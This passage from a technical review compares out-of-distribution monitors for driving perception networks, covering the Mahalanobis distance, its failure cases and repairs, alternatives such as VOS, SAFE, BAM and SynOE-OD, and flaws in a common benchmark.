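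Their alternative uses nuScenes, which has labels for animals, debris, strollers and other rare classes that its standard test leaves out. They removed every training scene that contained any of these objects, about 35% of the training data, and trained CenterPoint on the rest. CenterPoint's mAP fell only from 55.6 to 54.1. The rare objects in the validation scenes serve as real unknown objects in their natural surroundings.

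The validation scenes contain 4,513 of them, but 3,332 (74%) belong to a single class, "pushable-pullable", for objects that people push or pull along. Only 37 are animals. The overall score therefore mostly reflects how well a monitor handles one kind of object. As in the earlier tests, the score also leaves out objects that the detector missed.

For their own monitor, Kösel and colleagues made artificial unknown objects by scaling the length, width and height of known ones separately, usually to 10–50% of the original size and sometimes to 150–300%. They then trained a small network to separate the features of normal and distorted objects. The network also receives the predicted box and class scores, so it can detect, for instance, a "pedestrian" of an impossible size.

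| Monitor | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint's own confidence | 0.85 | 63% |
| Softmax confidence | 0.89 | 45% |
| ODIN | 0.88 | 49% |
| Normalizing flow | 0.67 | 86% |
| Trained network | 0.89 | 37% |

The trained network has the lowest FPR95, but its AUROC is almost the same as that of softmax confidence. Unknown objects are rare, so even an FPR95 of 37% would mean many false alarms. If CenterPoint had found every labelled object, a threshold that accepts 95% of the known ones would flag about 10,200 known objects and 2,800 unknown ones, making nearly four out of five alarms false.

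The normalizing flow had one of the best scores in Huang and colleagues' test but the worst here. The detector, dataset and settings all changed, so pasted objects may not be the only cause of the drop. The flow's AUROC also varied a lot between training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.13. Still, a monitor's rank on one LiDAR test is a poor predictor of its rank on another.

Kösel and colleagues didn't include the Mahalanobis distance. *ALOOD* (Kösel, Schreiber and colleagues, 2026), a newer study by much of the same team, tests another monitor on the same benchmark and also leaves out the distance. It trains a small network to match each object's LiDAR features to the text features that CLIP, a language-and-image model, produces for a sentence such as "This object is a pedestrian". The monitor treats an object as unknown if its features match none of the known classes well.

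ALOOD had a better AUROC than the 2024 monitor on the original version of CenterPoint, but a worse FPR95. On a version that sorts points into columns, as PointPillars does, ALOOD was much better. The 2024 monitor's results therefore don't carry over well even to another version of the same detector. The only LiDAR box-detection score for the Mahalanobis distance among these studies is 0.84, on pasted objects, and the score could be higher or lower on the more realistic benchmark.

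### Pixels, risk and coverage

Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, measure whether rejecting pixels with a large Mahalanobis distance leaves fewer errors among the remaining pixels. This test is closer to what a car needs. Their networks do semantic segmentation, so the results apply to pixel labels rather than bounding boxes.

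Henriksson and colleagues used three networks trained on Cityscapes: PSPNet and two versions of DeepLab v3+, one with a large backbone (ResNet101) and the other with a small backbone (MobileNet). Each network outputs a vector of 19 numbers for every pixel, one per class. The monitor uses these output vectors, whereas most other versions of the method use inner features. For each class, they took up to a million correctly labelled training pixels and calculated the mean and covariance of their vectors. The monitor measures each new pixel's distance from the mean of its predicted class.

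A risk-coverage curve shows how the error rate among accepted pixels (the risk) changes as the monitor becomes stricter and accepts a smaller share of all pixels (the coverage). The table compares a useful monitor with a harmful one for a hypothetical network that labels 1,000 pixels and gets 200 wrong. Each monitor rejects 300 pixels.

| Monitor | Wrong pixels among the 300 rejected | Wrong pixels among the 700 accepted | Coverage | Risk |
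|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 100% | 20% |
| Useful | 150 | 50 | 70% | 7% |
| Harmful | 30 | 170 | 70% | 24% |

Rejecting pixels lowers risk only if they are wrong more often than the accepted ones. In the last row, the rejected pixels are wrong only 10% of the time, so rejecting them makes the remaining labels worse on average.

Henriksson and colleagues define risk as 1 minus the IoU between the predicted and true areas. This is stricter than a simple error rate because it counts both missed and falsely added pixels. Their example safety requirement is a risk of at most 15% with at least 50% coverage. The next table shows PSPNet's results on unseen images, with those of the larger DeepLab network in the last column. Each AUROC comes from a single dataset, so it appears to measure how well the distance separates correctly labelled pixels from wrongly labelled ones.

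| Test images | Risk before rejection | AUROC | Coverage at 15% risk | Same, larger DeepLab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes validation | 17.5% | 0.89 | 99.19% | 98.67% |
| KITTI validation | 27.2% | 0.76 | 86.19% | 93.48% |
| A2D2 | 40.6% | 0.64 | 0.27% | 42.66% |
| BDD100K, USA | 53.1% | 0.63 | 0.08% | 0.61% |
| BDD100K, Israel | 54.9% | 0.61 | 0.16% | 0.07% |

On Cityscapes, the network was already close to the requirement, so the 99% coverage doesn't show much about the monitor. The best evidence for the monitor comes from KITTI, whose images are from a city and camera that the network had not been trained on. There, the monitor reduced the risk from 27% to 15% by rejecting about 14% of the pixels. The small DeepLab network did less well on KITTI, keeping only 46% of the pixels.

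On the American BDD100K images, PSPNet makes so many errors that the monitor has to reject almost everything. Coverage is 0.08%, or about 740 of a frame's 920,000 pixels. The distance also becomes much worse at identifying errors, with AUROC falling from 0.89 to 0.63. Without that drop, rejecting almost everything would be an acceptable response to a network that performs this badly. Even with the larger DeepLab network, accepting half the pixels would mean a risk of about 29%.

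Some of this decline comes from the data. Not all BDD100K images are forward-facing, and A2D2 splits some classes more finely than Cityscapes does, so some "errors" may only be labelling differences, which no monitor could be expected to flag. But BDD100K uses the same 19 classes as the Cityscapes benchmark, and its results are the worst.

For PSPNet, risk sometimes rose as the monitor became stricter, as with the harmful monitor in the example. Henriksson and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence, which leads the monitor to remove correct pixels instead of wrong ones. Computing the distance from output vectors probably contributes. If the network misclassifies a patch of road with high confidence, its output can look just like the output for a patch it classifies correctly with high confidence, and the distance will be small. A pixel near the edge of a car that is classified correctly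 but with low confidence has an unusual output and gets rejected. Inner features might separate these cases better, but Henriksson and colleagues didn't test them.

The study's method of setting thresholds probably makes the monitor look better than it would be in a car. For each image, Henriksson and colleagues tried 60 thresholds between the smallest and largest distance in that image, then averaged the results over the dataset. Suppose the distances in a clear image range from 1 to 10, and fog multiplies them all by ten. The middle threshold is 5.5 in the clear image and 55 in the foggy one, so the monitor accepts the same pixels in both. With a fixed threshold of 5.5, it would reject every pixel of the foggy image.

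A car can't choose the best threshold for each image, because that requires knowing which pixels are wrong. Henriksson and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure isn't feasible on the road and that it shows the monitor's best possible performance. A realistic test would fix one threshold using Cityscapes images and apply it to the other datasets. Coverage on KITTI could then be well below 86%, or the risk well above 15%.

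## When does the distance give the wrong answer, and what repairs it?

The results for roadside objects in Huang and colleagues' LiDAR test showed that the Gaussian model can miss information in the features. The distance works as intended only if each class's features are Gaussian, all classes share one covariance, there is enough training data to estimate and invert that covariance, and unfamiliar inputs land far from every class mean.

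### Features that aren't Gaussian

Müller and Hein compared two ImageNet classifiers on NINCO, a set of photos that contain none of the ImageNet classes. The plain distance had an FPR95 of 58% with SwinV2 and 31% with a vision transformer (ViT), although SwinV2 was the more accurate classifier.

The two networks differ in how much their feature vectors vary in length (the square root of the sum of the squared features). Gaussian vectors with many features have nearly the same length. For example, with 1,024 independent features of mean 0 and variance 1, the length averages about 32, with a standard deviation of only 0.7. The ViT's lengths varied roughly as much as its fitted Gaussians predicted, but SwinV2's varied far more, both between classes and within them.

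In SwinV2, the distance increased with the length of the vector, whether or not the image was familiar. Many unfamiliar images had short vectors, so the monitor accepted them. The monitor detected fewer unfamiliar images when Müller and Hein artificially shortened those images' vectors, and more when they lengthened them.

The monitor often fails to flag black or single-colour images because they activate the network only weakly. Fog, darkness and a dirty lens also remove contrast, so they could cause the same failure in a car, but Müller and Hein didn't test driving images.

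### One covariance for unequal classes

Suppose a detector has one feature, with a variance of 1 for pedestrians and 9 for lorries, and the two classes are equally common and far apart. The shared variance is 5. A threshold that accepts 95% of all objects lies about 4.9 units from either mean and rejects 10% of lorries but almost no pedestrians. An unknown object four standard deviations from the pedestrian mean passes as a pedestrian.

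Müller and Hein measured how far each class's variance differs from the shared variance. The typical difference was about 50% in SwinV2, compared with about 22% in the ViT. SwinV2's false alarms were also spread unevenly across classes. The 5% of familiar images that the monitor rejected came from 634 of the 1,000 classes, whereas random rejections would have come from roughly 900.

### Too few examples to invert the covariance

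A variance close to zero can dominate the distance. Take two uncorrelated features with means of 0 and variances of 4 and 0.0001:

| Point | Squared distance | With 0.01 added to each variance |
|---|---|---|
| (6, 0) | 36 / 4 = 9 | 9.0 |
| (0, 0.05) | 0.0025 / 0.0001 = 25 | 0.25 |

A change of 0.05 in the nearly constant feature outweighs a change of 6 in the other. That weighting may be right if the nearly constant feature really is so stable. But if a small training sample puts its variance at 0.00002 by chance, an ordinary deviation of 0.01 contributes 5 to the squared distance instead of 1. A common precaution is to add a small constant to every variance, but this also makes the monitor almost ignore the nearly constant feature, which is a loss if unknown objects differ from known ones in that feature.

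Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*, studied the problem with simulated data whose true covariance they knew. They drew 5,000 points with 2,000 independent features, estimated the covariance, and measured the distances of fresh points from the same distribution. For d features and n training points, the average squared distance of fresh Gaussian points is about

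d · n / (n − d),

instead of d. Here that is 3,333 instead of 2,000, so a typical fresh point lies about 58 units from the mean when it should lie 45 away. In the simulation, unfamiliar points stood out only at distances above 62. With 20,000 training points, the limit fell to 50.

Setting the threshold on held-out data corrects for the higher average, but not for the extra scatter. Maciejewski and colleagues report that for unfamiliar points shifted by 8 units, the separation from familiar ones rose from 39 to 154 when the sample grew from 5,000 to 50,000. But their measure is a test statistic that increases with the number of test points, which also grew tenfold. Adjusted for that, the separation improved by only about a quarter. More data solves only part of the problem, because even with a perfectly known covariance, random variation in 2,000 features would largely hide a shift of 8 and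 the AUROC would be about 0.76.

An earlier paper by the same team, *Why Out-of-distribution Detection in CNNs Does Not Like Mahalanobis* (Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski, 2021), makes a stronger case against the distance. In a simulation of two classes with 1,000 features and 1,000 training points each, the distance did no better than guessing, while the Local Outlier Factor (LOF) had an AUROC above 0.80. LOF compares the density of training points around a new point with the density around its neighbours.

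This simulation favours LOF because the simulated features are uncorrelated and have equal variances. The ordinary distance that LOF uses already suits such data, whereas the Mahalanobis monitor has to estimate about half a million covariances whose true values are all zero. The gap was much smaller on real photos. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data, the AUROC was 0.905 for Lee and colleagues' full method and 0.924 for LOF, and the two were almost equal on several easier tests. However, LOF has to search the stored training vectors for every new input.

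The 2022 paper compared simpler versions of the distance on real photos, using only the last layer's features. The table shows the AUROC.

| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | Ordinary distance | Variances only | Shared covariance | One covariance per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
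| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

The shared covariance is never the best choice here, and the ordinary distance beats it in three of the four rows. The last column is doubtful for CIFAR-100 because each class has only 500 training images for 1,664 features, so its covariance matrix has no true inverse. On images of pure noise, both versions with a full covariance were perfect.

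### Why does it work at all?

The original method's assumptions are often false, so its good results need another explanation. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, looked for one in a CIFAR-10 classifier with 512 features. They rotated the feature axes to remove the correlations and sorted the new axes by variance.

The nine directions with the most variance accounted for about 70% of the total. A simple classifier using only those nine was 94.1% accurate, the same as one using all 512, while one using only the other 503 was 20.5% accurate. The 503 directions therefore contain little information about the class, but they were better than the top nine for recognising unfamiliar images. With house numbers as the unfamiliar data, a distance computed from the 503 alone had an AUROC of 0.94, the same as the full distance, while the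 top nine had 0.88.

Familiar images hardly vary in these directions, while unfamiliar ones vary more, and the distance magnifies the difference. Kamoi and Kobayashi also replaced the class Gaussians with a single Gaussian for all the training data, and the AUROC stayed at 0.94. Lee and colleagues had derived the distance from a model of how the network chooses between classes, but here it worked just as well without class information.

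If the alarm comes mostly from directions that the classifier barely uses, an input can be very unfamiliar and still get the right label, so unfamiliarity may be a poor sign of error. The distance and the confidence score would also carry different information. Kamoi and Kobayashi combined the distance with ODIN, tuned the combination on house numbers and tested it on photos of scenes. For a CIFAR-10 network, the AUROC was 0.86 for the distance, 0.81 for ODIN and 0.98 for both together. For a CIFAR-100 network, the combination reached only 0.52.

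### Unfamiliar inputs that land close

House numbers look nothing like the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10. A harder and more relevant test uses unfamiliar images that resemble the familiar ones, as a mobility scooter resembles a motorcycle. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, used CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data. (This is a different team from the one behind Faster R-CNN.)

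Here the high-variance directions were the most useful for detecting unfamiliar images. Unfamiliar images had clearly larger distances than familiar ones in the top 120 directions, but about the same distances in the rest, so including every direction added noise that obscured the difference. The full distance had an AUROC of 0.75, while the top 76 directions alone reached 0.80. Fitting a single Gaussian to all the data, which had worked so well for Kamoi and Kobayashi, gave only 0.53.

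The results don't contradict each other, because the unfamiliar images differ. The most useful directions also depend on the network. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* tested directions separately in several ImageNet networks and found that some networks needed only a few high-variance directions, while one ViT worked best with mainly low-variance ones. Engineers therefore can't safely delete either group in advance.

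The best layer to monitor also varies. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023), in *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, added artificial defects to medical images and found that different defects were easiest to recognise at different depths of the network. Separate monitors at several depths were more robust than a single monitor. In a car, the extra monitors would also produce more false alarms, as Hashemi and colleagues found when they monitored four layers instead of one.

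### Subtracting what all the classes have in common

Ren and colleagues' repair is the relative Mahalanobis distance. For class c it is

d²_rel,c = d²_c − d²_0,

where d²_c is the usual squared distance to the class and d²_0 is the squared distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data without labels. The monitor uses the smallest relative distance over the classes.

Their simulation shows why this can help. It has 1,024 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 0.25 within a class. Two classes have means of 1 and −1 in the first feature and identical means in the others. For unfamiliar points, the first feature is centred on 3 or −3.

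The first feature adds (2 / 0.25)² = 64 to the squared distance of an unfamiliar point at 3. The other 1,023 features add about 1,023 to every point's squared distance, give or take 45. This variation hides much of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar points, and the AUROC is 0.83. In the relative distance, those 1,023 features contribute almost equally to both terms and largely cancel. The first feature has an overall variance of 1.0625, so the relative distance is about 64 − 9/1.0625 = 55.5 for the unfamiliar point and about −0.9 for a familiar point at 1, and the AUROC rises to 1.00.

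The subtraction can also remove a real warning. Suppose a point's first feature is normal but its second is 20 standard deviations from the mean. The second feature adds 400 to both distances, and the subtraction cancels it. A monitor using the relative distance therefore accepts a point that it would easily reject using the plain distance.

On real images, the benefit depended on training. The table gives the AUROC for separating CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10.

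| Network | Plain distance | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on CIFAR-100 only | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| ViT trained on other images | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| The same ViT, then trained on CIFAR-100 | 0.94 | 0.93 |

The relative distance also did better on a network that classifies DNA sequences. As training raised the network's test accuracy from 82% to 86%, the plain distance's AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.53, while the relative distance's AUROC improved. A monitor can evidently stop working after a software update, even if the update makes the network more accurate.

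### Removing the length of the vector

Müller and Hein's repair, Mahalanobis++, divides each feature vector x by its length before computing the means, covariance and distances:

x̂ = x / ‖x‖.

Dividing a feature vector by its length gives it a length of 1. For example, (3, 4) has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8). In SwinV2, this normalization brought the features closer to a Gaussian distribution and reduced the typical difference between class and shared variances from about 50% to 35%. The FPR95 on NINCO fell from 58% to 31%.

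Normalisation also fixed the problem with very simple images. Müller and Hein ran 17 tests with artificial patterns and noise on each of three networks, counting an FPR95 of 10% or more as a failure. The plain distance failed 5, 10 and 14 of the tests, and the normalised distance failed none. Only three of their 44 ImageNet networks did worse after normalisation, and two of those were ViTs whose vector lengths were already well behaved.

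But length can be informative. In the earlier three-class example, the typical car was at (3, 1) and unknown object B was at (9, 3). Both become (0.95, 0.32) after normalisation, so the monitor can no longer distinguish them.

*A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* proposes dividing the vector x by ‖x‖^β, where the exponent β is adjustable. A β of 0 leaves the vector unchanged, and a β of 1 gives Mahalanobis++. The best β varied widely between networks and between unfamiliar datasets, and was sometimes negative. The paper's method selects β using only normal data, based on the number of directions in which neighbouring points vary and how quickly the variance falls from one direction to the next.

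### Using the distances to all the classes

*MahaVar* starts from the observation that a familiar image is usually close to one class and far from all the others, while an unfamiliar one is more evenly distant from them. It normalises the features and then computes

S = −min_c d²_c + α · Var_c(d²_c),

where Var_c is the variance of the squared distances across the classes and α sets its weight. A higher S means a more familiar input.

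The two-class example with means at (0, 0) and (8, 0) shows the effect of the extra term. The table leaves out normalisation and sets α to 0.1.

| Point | Squared distances to the two classes | Variance | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 1 and 9 | 16 | 0.6 |
| (4, 0) | 4 and 4 | 0 | −4 |
| (20, 0) | 100 and 36 | 1,024 | 66.4 |

The point halfway between the classes now gets a lower score, so the monitor responds to some of the ambiguity that the plain distance ignores. But the distant point gets by far the highest score, although it is the least familiar. Normalising first limits this danger by giving every vector the same length. A large α is still harmful. For one ImageNet network, raising it from 0.05 to 0.2 reduced the AUROC from 0.93 to 0.89. The paper chose α using a validation set that included unfamiliar images, which brings back some of the tuning problem in the 2018 method.

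### How much do the repairs gain?

The table below shows the average FPR95 for three groups of results, all of which use ImageNet and the same five collections of unfamiliar images. Müller and Hein tested 44 networks, the geometry paper tested 12, and *MahaVar* tested three.

| Networks | Plain | Relative | Normalised | Normalised and relative | Normalised, with variance term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
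| 44 | 42.5% | 41.8% | 34.9% | 38.9% | – |
| 12 | 37.2% | 37.2% | 36.0% | 36.1% | – |
| 3 | 62.9% | – | 47.4% | – | 44.7% |

Normalisation is the best-supported repair, but its average gain ranges from about 1 to 15 percentage points depending on the networks tested. Choosing β for each network improved the 12-network average only slightly more, to 35.3%. The relative distance barely changes the averages, and it did clearly worse than the plain distance on Müller and Hein's three standard ResNets, a type of network that many object detectors use as a backbone. On ResNet-50, its FPR95 was 62.5%, compared with 49.5% for the plain distance.

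The variance term adds less than normalisation does. It helped least on a ViT with 768 features and 1,000 classes, because the theory behind it requires class means that are all equally far apart, and 1,000 such means need at least 999 dimensions. A driving detector with ten classes and hundreds of features has more than enough dimensions, but its classes may not be evenly spaced, since a car probably resembles a lorry more than it does a pedestrian. On CIFAR-10, which also has ten classes, the term reduced the FPR95 from 49.6% to 45.6% but raised the AUROC only from 0.908 to 0.911.

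### Do they work on object detectors?

Researchers have tested these three repairs mainly on image classification, and apparently no one has published a test of any of them on an object detector. Montoya and colleagues come closest. They tested the plain distance on boxes from Faster R-CNN and RT-DETR, but their list of methods includes none of the repairs. Good results on natural images also don't show that a monitor can resist inputs deliberately crafted to fool it.

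The results could differ on driving data because road scenes contain far more cars than, say, trains, while ImageNet has similar numbers of images per class. If 99% of the training objects were cars, the overall Gaussian in the relative distance would closely resemble the car Gaussian. In Ren and colleagues' simulation, if the class at 1 made up 99% of the data, the relative distance of the unfamiliar point at 3 would fall from 55.5 to about 24. Engineers would also have to decide whether to include background regions in the overall Gaussian, a question that doesn't arise for a classifier with one label per image.

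A fair test could reuse Montoya and colleagues' boxes and compare the plain and repaired distances on the same features. The repairs would help most with unknown objects that resemble known ones, because detectors often put boxes on these and give them a known label. Even in these cases, the monitors in the study correctly identified only about 14% of the unknown objects on average.

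## Do other monitors recognise unknown objects better?

Repairs such as Mahalanobis++ change how the distance is calculated, but other methods replace it. VOS, SAFE and BAM score each box that a detector outputs, while SynOE-OD trains the detector itself to label boxes "unknown". VOS and SAFE beat the Mahalanobis distance in their own papers, and the experiments for BAM and SynOE-OD don't include it. But the scores for VOS, SAFE and BAM come largely from one benchmark, and two audits in 2025 found serious problems with it.

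### VOS: inventing outliers from the same Gaussians

VOS, short for virtual outlier synthesis, is the closest relative of the Mahalanobis monitor. Du and colleagues assume that the feature vectors of each class form a Gaussian cloud and that all the clouds share one covariance. The Mahalanobis monitor fits these clouds to a finished detector. VOS fits them while the detector is still training, and uses them to invent unknown objects:

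1. For each class, it stores recent feature vectors (1,000 for PASCAL VOC, 300 for BDD100K) and calculates the class means and the shared covariance from them.
2. It draws 10,000 random vectors from each class's Gaussian and keeps the least likely one, which is the one with the largest Mahalanobis distance.
3. It trains the detector to give real objects a low "energy" and these artificial outliers a high one.

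The outliers lie just outside the clusters of feature vectors from known classes. With 1,024 Gaussian features, a typical vector is about 32 units from its class mean, and the least likely of 10,000 vectors is only about 35 units away. Du and colleagues want the outliers this close so that the detector learns a tight boundary around the known classes.

The energy of a box is

E = −ln Σ_k w_k · exp(f_k),

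where f_k is the detector's score for class k and w_k is a learned weight. It is low when at least one class score is high. Unlike softmax, energy also depends on the size of the scores. The earlier three-class example shows what this changes, with all weights set to 1.

| Input | Scores (car, pedestrian, cyclist) | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Typical car | 3, 1, −4 | −3.1 |
| Unknown object A | 0.3, 0.1, −0.4 | −1.1 |
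| Unknown object B | 9, 3, −12 | −9.0 |

Energy correctly makes object A look more suspicious than the car, but it makes object B look the most familiar of the three, although B is the farthest from the training data. Ordinary training does not reward the network for including the distance term in its scores, because that term cancels in softmax. VOS compensates by adding a penalty for outliers with low energy. A small extra network then converts the energy into a probability that the object is known.

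On BDD100K, VOS had an FPR95 of 44% with COCO photos as the unfamiliar images and 36% with OpenImages, compared with 58% and 60% for the Mahalanobis distance. Its AUROC was only about 0.02 higher in each case. Du and colleagues used a simple version of the distance that leaves the pixels unchanged, because the way Faster R-CNN crops regions prevents the calculation needed to change them from running back to the image.

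VOS adds almost no computation while the car is driving, since the energy is a short sum for each box, and it hardly changes the detector's mAP. But engineers have to retrain the detector. The fitted Gaussians may also matter less than the method's description suggests. On PASCAL VOC with COCO photos, the AUROC was 0.89 for VOS and 0.86 when Du and colleagues used random noise as the outliers. Training on real photos of unknown objects gave 0.90.

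### SAFE: a small classifier on backbone features

In *SAFE*, Wilson, Fischer and colleagues (2022) leave the detector unchanged and train a separate small network to check its boxes. This network takes its input from four backbone layers, chosen because each is part of a shortcut past several other layers and feeds into batch normalisation. The shortcut helps to preserve small differences between inputs. Batch normalisation rescales features using averages and variances from the training images, so inputs that don't match those averages can produce abnormally large values.

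The classifier needs examples of abnormal features, so Wilson and colleagues make them from ordinary training images:

1. Run the detector on an image and record its boxes.
2. Change every pixel slightly, in whichever direction increases the detector's error.
3. Extract the features inside the same boxes from the original and the altered image. With a ResNet-50 backbone, this gives 3,840 numbers per box.
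4. Train the small network to tell the two sets of features apart.

On the road, the monitor uses only features the detector has already computed and runs the small network once per box. With the same backbone as VOS, its FPR95 on BDD100K was 33% for COCO and 16% for OpenImages, with AUROCs of 0.89 and 0.95. These results are much better than those of both VOS and the Mahalanobis distance.

The choice of layers matters a lot. On PASCAL VOC, SAFE's four layers gave AUROCs of 0.92 for OpenImages and 0.80 for COCO, while four random layers from the rest of the backbone gave 0.69 and 0.65. Using all 60 layers worked about as well as SAFE but required a much larger classifier.

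However, SAFE does worse than softmax confidence on PASCAL VOC with COCO, with an AUROC of 0.80 against 0.83, possibly because the network has learned to spot faint pixel changes, which have little to do with whether an object is a horse or a zebra. It might also react to differences in cameras or image compression between photo collections. Wilson and colleagues don't test this directly.

They also had to choose how strongly to alter the pixels, and they measured the effect of that choice on the benchmark's own unfamiliar images. This is a milder form of the tuning problem in the 2018 Mahalanobis method. On BDD100K, though, SAFE beat VOS at every strength from 1 to 20, so its advantage there doesn't depend on choosing a particular strength in that range.

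### BAM: boxes in feature space

A single Gaussian fits badly when a class has several clusters, such as buses seen from the front and from the side. *BAM* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2024) instead encloses the training features in many small boxes in feature space, which are unrelated to the boxes the detector draws on the image.

They first collect the feature vectors of all training detections and sort them by predicted class. A standard clustering method, k-means, splits each class into groups of perhaps 100 to 300 vectors. For each group, they build a box from the lowest and highest value of every feature. They then enlarge the boxes until the boxes contain 95% of the familiar detections. On the road, the monitor accepts a detection if its features fall inside any box for the predicted class.

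Suppose buses have a feature value between −5 and −1 when seen from the front and between 1 and 5 when seen from the side. One box for the whole class would run from −5 to 5 and accept a value of 0, whereas two boxes, one for each view, would reject it. Each box ignores correlations between features, but many small boxes can still approximate a complicated shape.

Wu and colleagues compared BAM with VOS on three backbones. The table shows the FPR95 for detectors trained on BDD100K.

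| Backbone | VOS, COCO | BAM, COCO | VOS, OpenImages | BAM, OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 49% | 38% | 42% | 31% |
| ResNet-101 | 37% | 23% | 21% | 9% |
| RegNetX-4.0 | 43% | 39% | 34% | 27% |

BAM did better than VOS in all six comparisons. But with OpenImages, switching VOS from ResNet-50 to ResNet-101 lowered its FPR95 by 21 points, about twice the reduction from replacing VOS with BAM on either backbone. Comparing scores from papers that used different backbones is therefore a poor way to judge which monitor is better.

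BAM requires no retraining, but it uses more memory than the Mahalanobis distance. Wu and colleagues needed about 7,000 boxes for BDD100K's "car" class. With 1,024 features, these boxes take up 57 megabytes, while a complete Mahalanobis monitor with ten classes takes up about 4 megabytes. BAM also increased the time per image from 85.4 to 94.4 milliseconds on BDD100K, but added only 0.3 milliseconds on KITTI, a smaller dataset.

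### SynOE-OD: painting unknown objects into street scenes

Unlike VOS, which creates synthetic feature vectors, SynOE-OD, the method of Ilyas and colleagues, creates synthetic visible objects. Training a network on examples of what it should treat as unknown is called outlier exposure. This extra training raised the share of hazards found in the RoadObstacle test from 26% to 85%.

Ilyas and colleagues used ChatGPT to list objects that would be unusual in a street scene. They then used the image generator Stable Diffusion to paint objects from 90 such classes onto empty road or over labelled objects. Stable Diffusion sometimes painted another car instead of the requested object, such as a penguin. The team used Grounding DINO to find these errors, and restoring 1,307 such cars to their original form and label raised the average precision for cars from 51.0 to 54.7. The final training set contained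 15,604 painted objects, 16% of all its labelled objects.

Twenty of the 90 classes also occur in the test sets, which could make the test too easy. When Ilyas and colleagues retrained DINO-DETR without them, average precision on unknown objects fell by at most 1.5 points, so the detector had evidently learned to find objects outside its training classes.

The method adds no monitor and so needs no extra computation at run time, but the retrained detector is slightly worse at finding some known objects. Average precision fell from 35.8 to 32.3 for bicycles and from 47.3 to 44.9 for motorcycles, but only by about one point for cars and pedestrians. The largest losses were in rare classes that the generator had sometimes painted over. Missing more cyclists would be a serious drawback, even if the detector found more unknown objects such as mattresses, but a training set with more cyclists might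 prevent this.

The paper gives no result on the BDD100K benchmark and doesn't test the Mahalanobis distance, but Ilyas and colleagues retrained VOS on the same street scenes. VOS found 2.9% of the unknown objects in RoadObstacle and 17.3% in LostAndFound, while an ordinary detector put boxes on 25.5% and 28.7%. The comparison may be unfair to VOS, because the ordinary detector got credit for any box, whatever its label. Even so, VOS found few of these real road hazards, though it looks strong on the usual benchmark.

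### What the usual benchmark counts

Du and colleagues assembled the benchmark for VOS, and later researchers adopted it. For a BDD100K detector, the familiar images are 10,000 from BDD100K's validation set. The unfamiliar images are 1,880 from COCO and 1,761 from OpenImages, which they checked by hand for known classes. Every box on a BDD100K image counts as familiar, and every box on a COCO or OpenImages image counts as unfamiliar.

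This scoring does not account for the detector's ordinary mistakes. If the detector labels a pedestrian "rider" in a BDD100K image, the box still counts as good, and a monitor that flags it gets a lower score.

The number of boxes also varies widely between datasets. In *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, Lee, Park and Kang (2026) ran the benchmark's Faster R-CNN and got 206,339 boxes on the BDD100K images, or about 21 per image. (This is a different team from the one behind the 2018 Mahalanobis method.) The COCO photos produced 2,382 boxes and the OpenImages photos 1,312, fewer than one per photo.

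### Known objects in the "unknown" photos

The original check had missed dining tables as well as the people whom Montoya and colleagues found in these photos. Dining tables are a known class in PASCAL VOC, but many photos of set tables had labels only for the cutlery, glasses and food. A detector that correctly boxes the table in such a photo is marked wrong, and so is a monitor that correctly accepts the box.

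They searched the labels for affected images and then looked at every remaining photo. For BDD100K, this removed 7 of the 1,880 COCO photos and 66 of the 1,761 OpenImages photos. They also rebuilt the PASCAL VOC test sets and added new photos, bringing the whole benchmark, called FindMeIfYouCan, to 7,767 images.

In their audit, He and colleagues counted objects instead of images. About 13% of the objects that detectors found in the supposedly unfamiliar photos belonged to known classes. The five researchers who published BAM in 2024 also worked on this audit, so they were criticising test sets they had used themselves.

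The 13% of "unknown" objects that are actually known would make even a perfect monitor look worse. Suppose a monitor rejects every truly unknown object and treats known objects the same way in every image. With a threshold that accepts 95% of known objects, it also accepts 95% of the known objects counted as unknown. Its measured FPR95 is then 0.95 × 13%, or about 12%, instead of zero. Its measured AUROC is 0.87 × 1 + 0.13 × 0.5, or about 0.94, instead of 1.

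BAM's FPR95 of 9% with OpenImages is better than this score for a perfect monitor. Either that test contains fewer known objects than average, or BAM rejects some known objects because they appear in everyday photos, in which case part of its good score would come from false alarms.

The two audits seem to differ on how badly the BDD100K test is affected. If 13% of the 2,382 boxes on COCO photos were on known objects, the seven photos that Montoya and colleagues removed would need to contain about 310 such boxes, an average of 44 each. The audits used different detectors, and the 13% may mostly reflect the PASCAL VOC tests, where people and tables are more common.

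### Objects that never get a box

Unknown objects without boxes don't affect these scores. The earlier figure of 59% for photos with no boxes is the worst of several that Montoya and colleagues report for Faster R-CNN.

| Training data | Unfamiliar photos | Ordinary Faster R-CNN | Trained with VOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K | OpenImages | 59% | 54% |
| BDD100K | COCO | 45% | 40% |
| PASCAL VOC | OpenImages | 27% | 24% |
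| PASCAL VOC | COCO | 36% | 33% |

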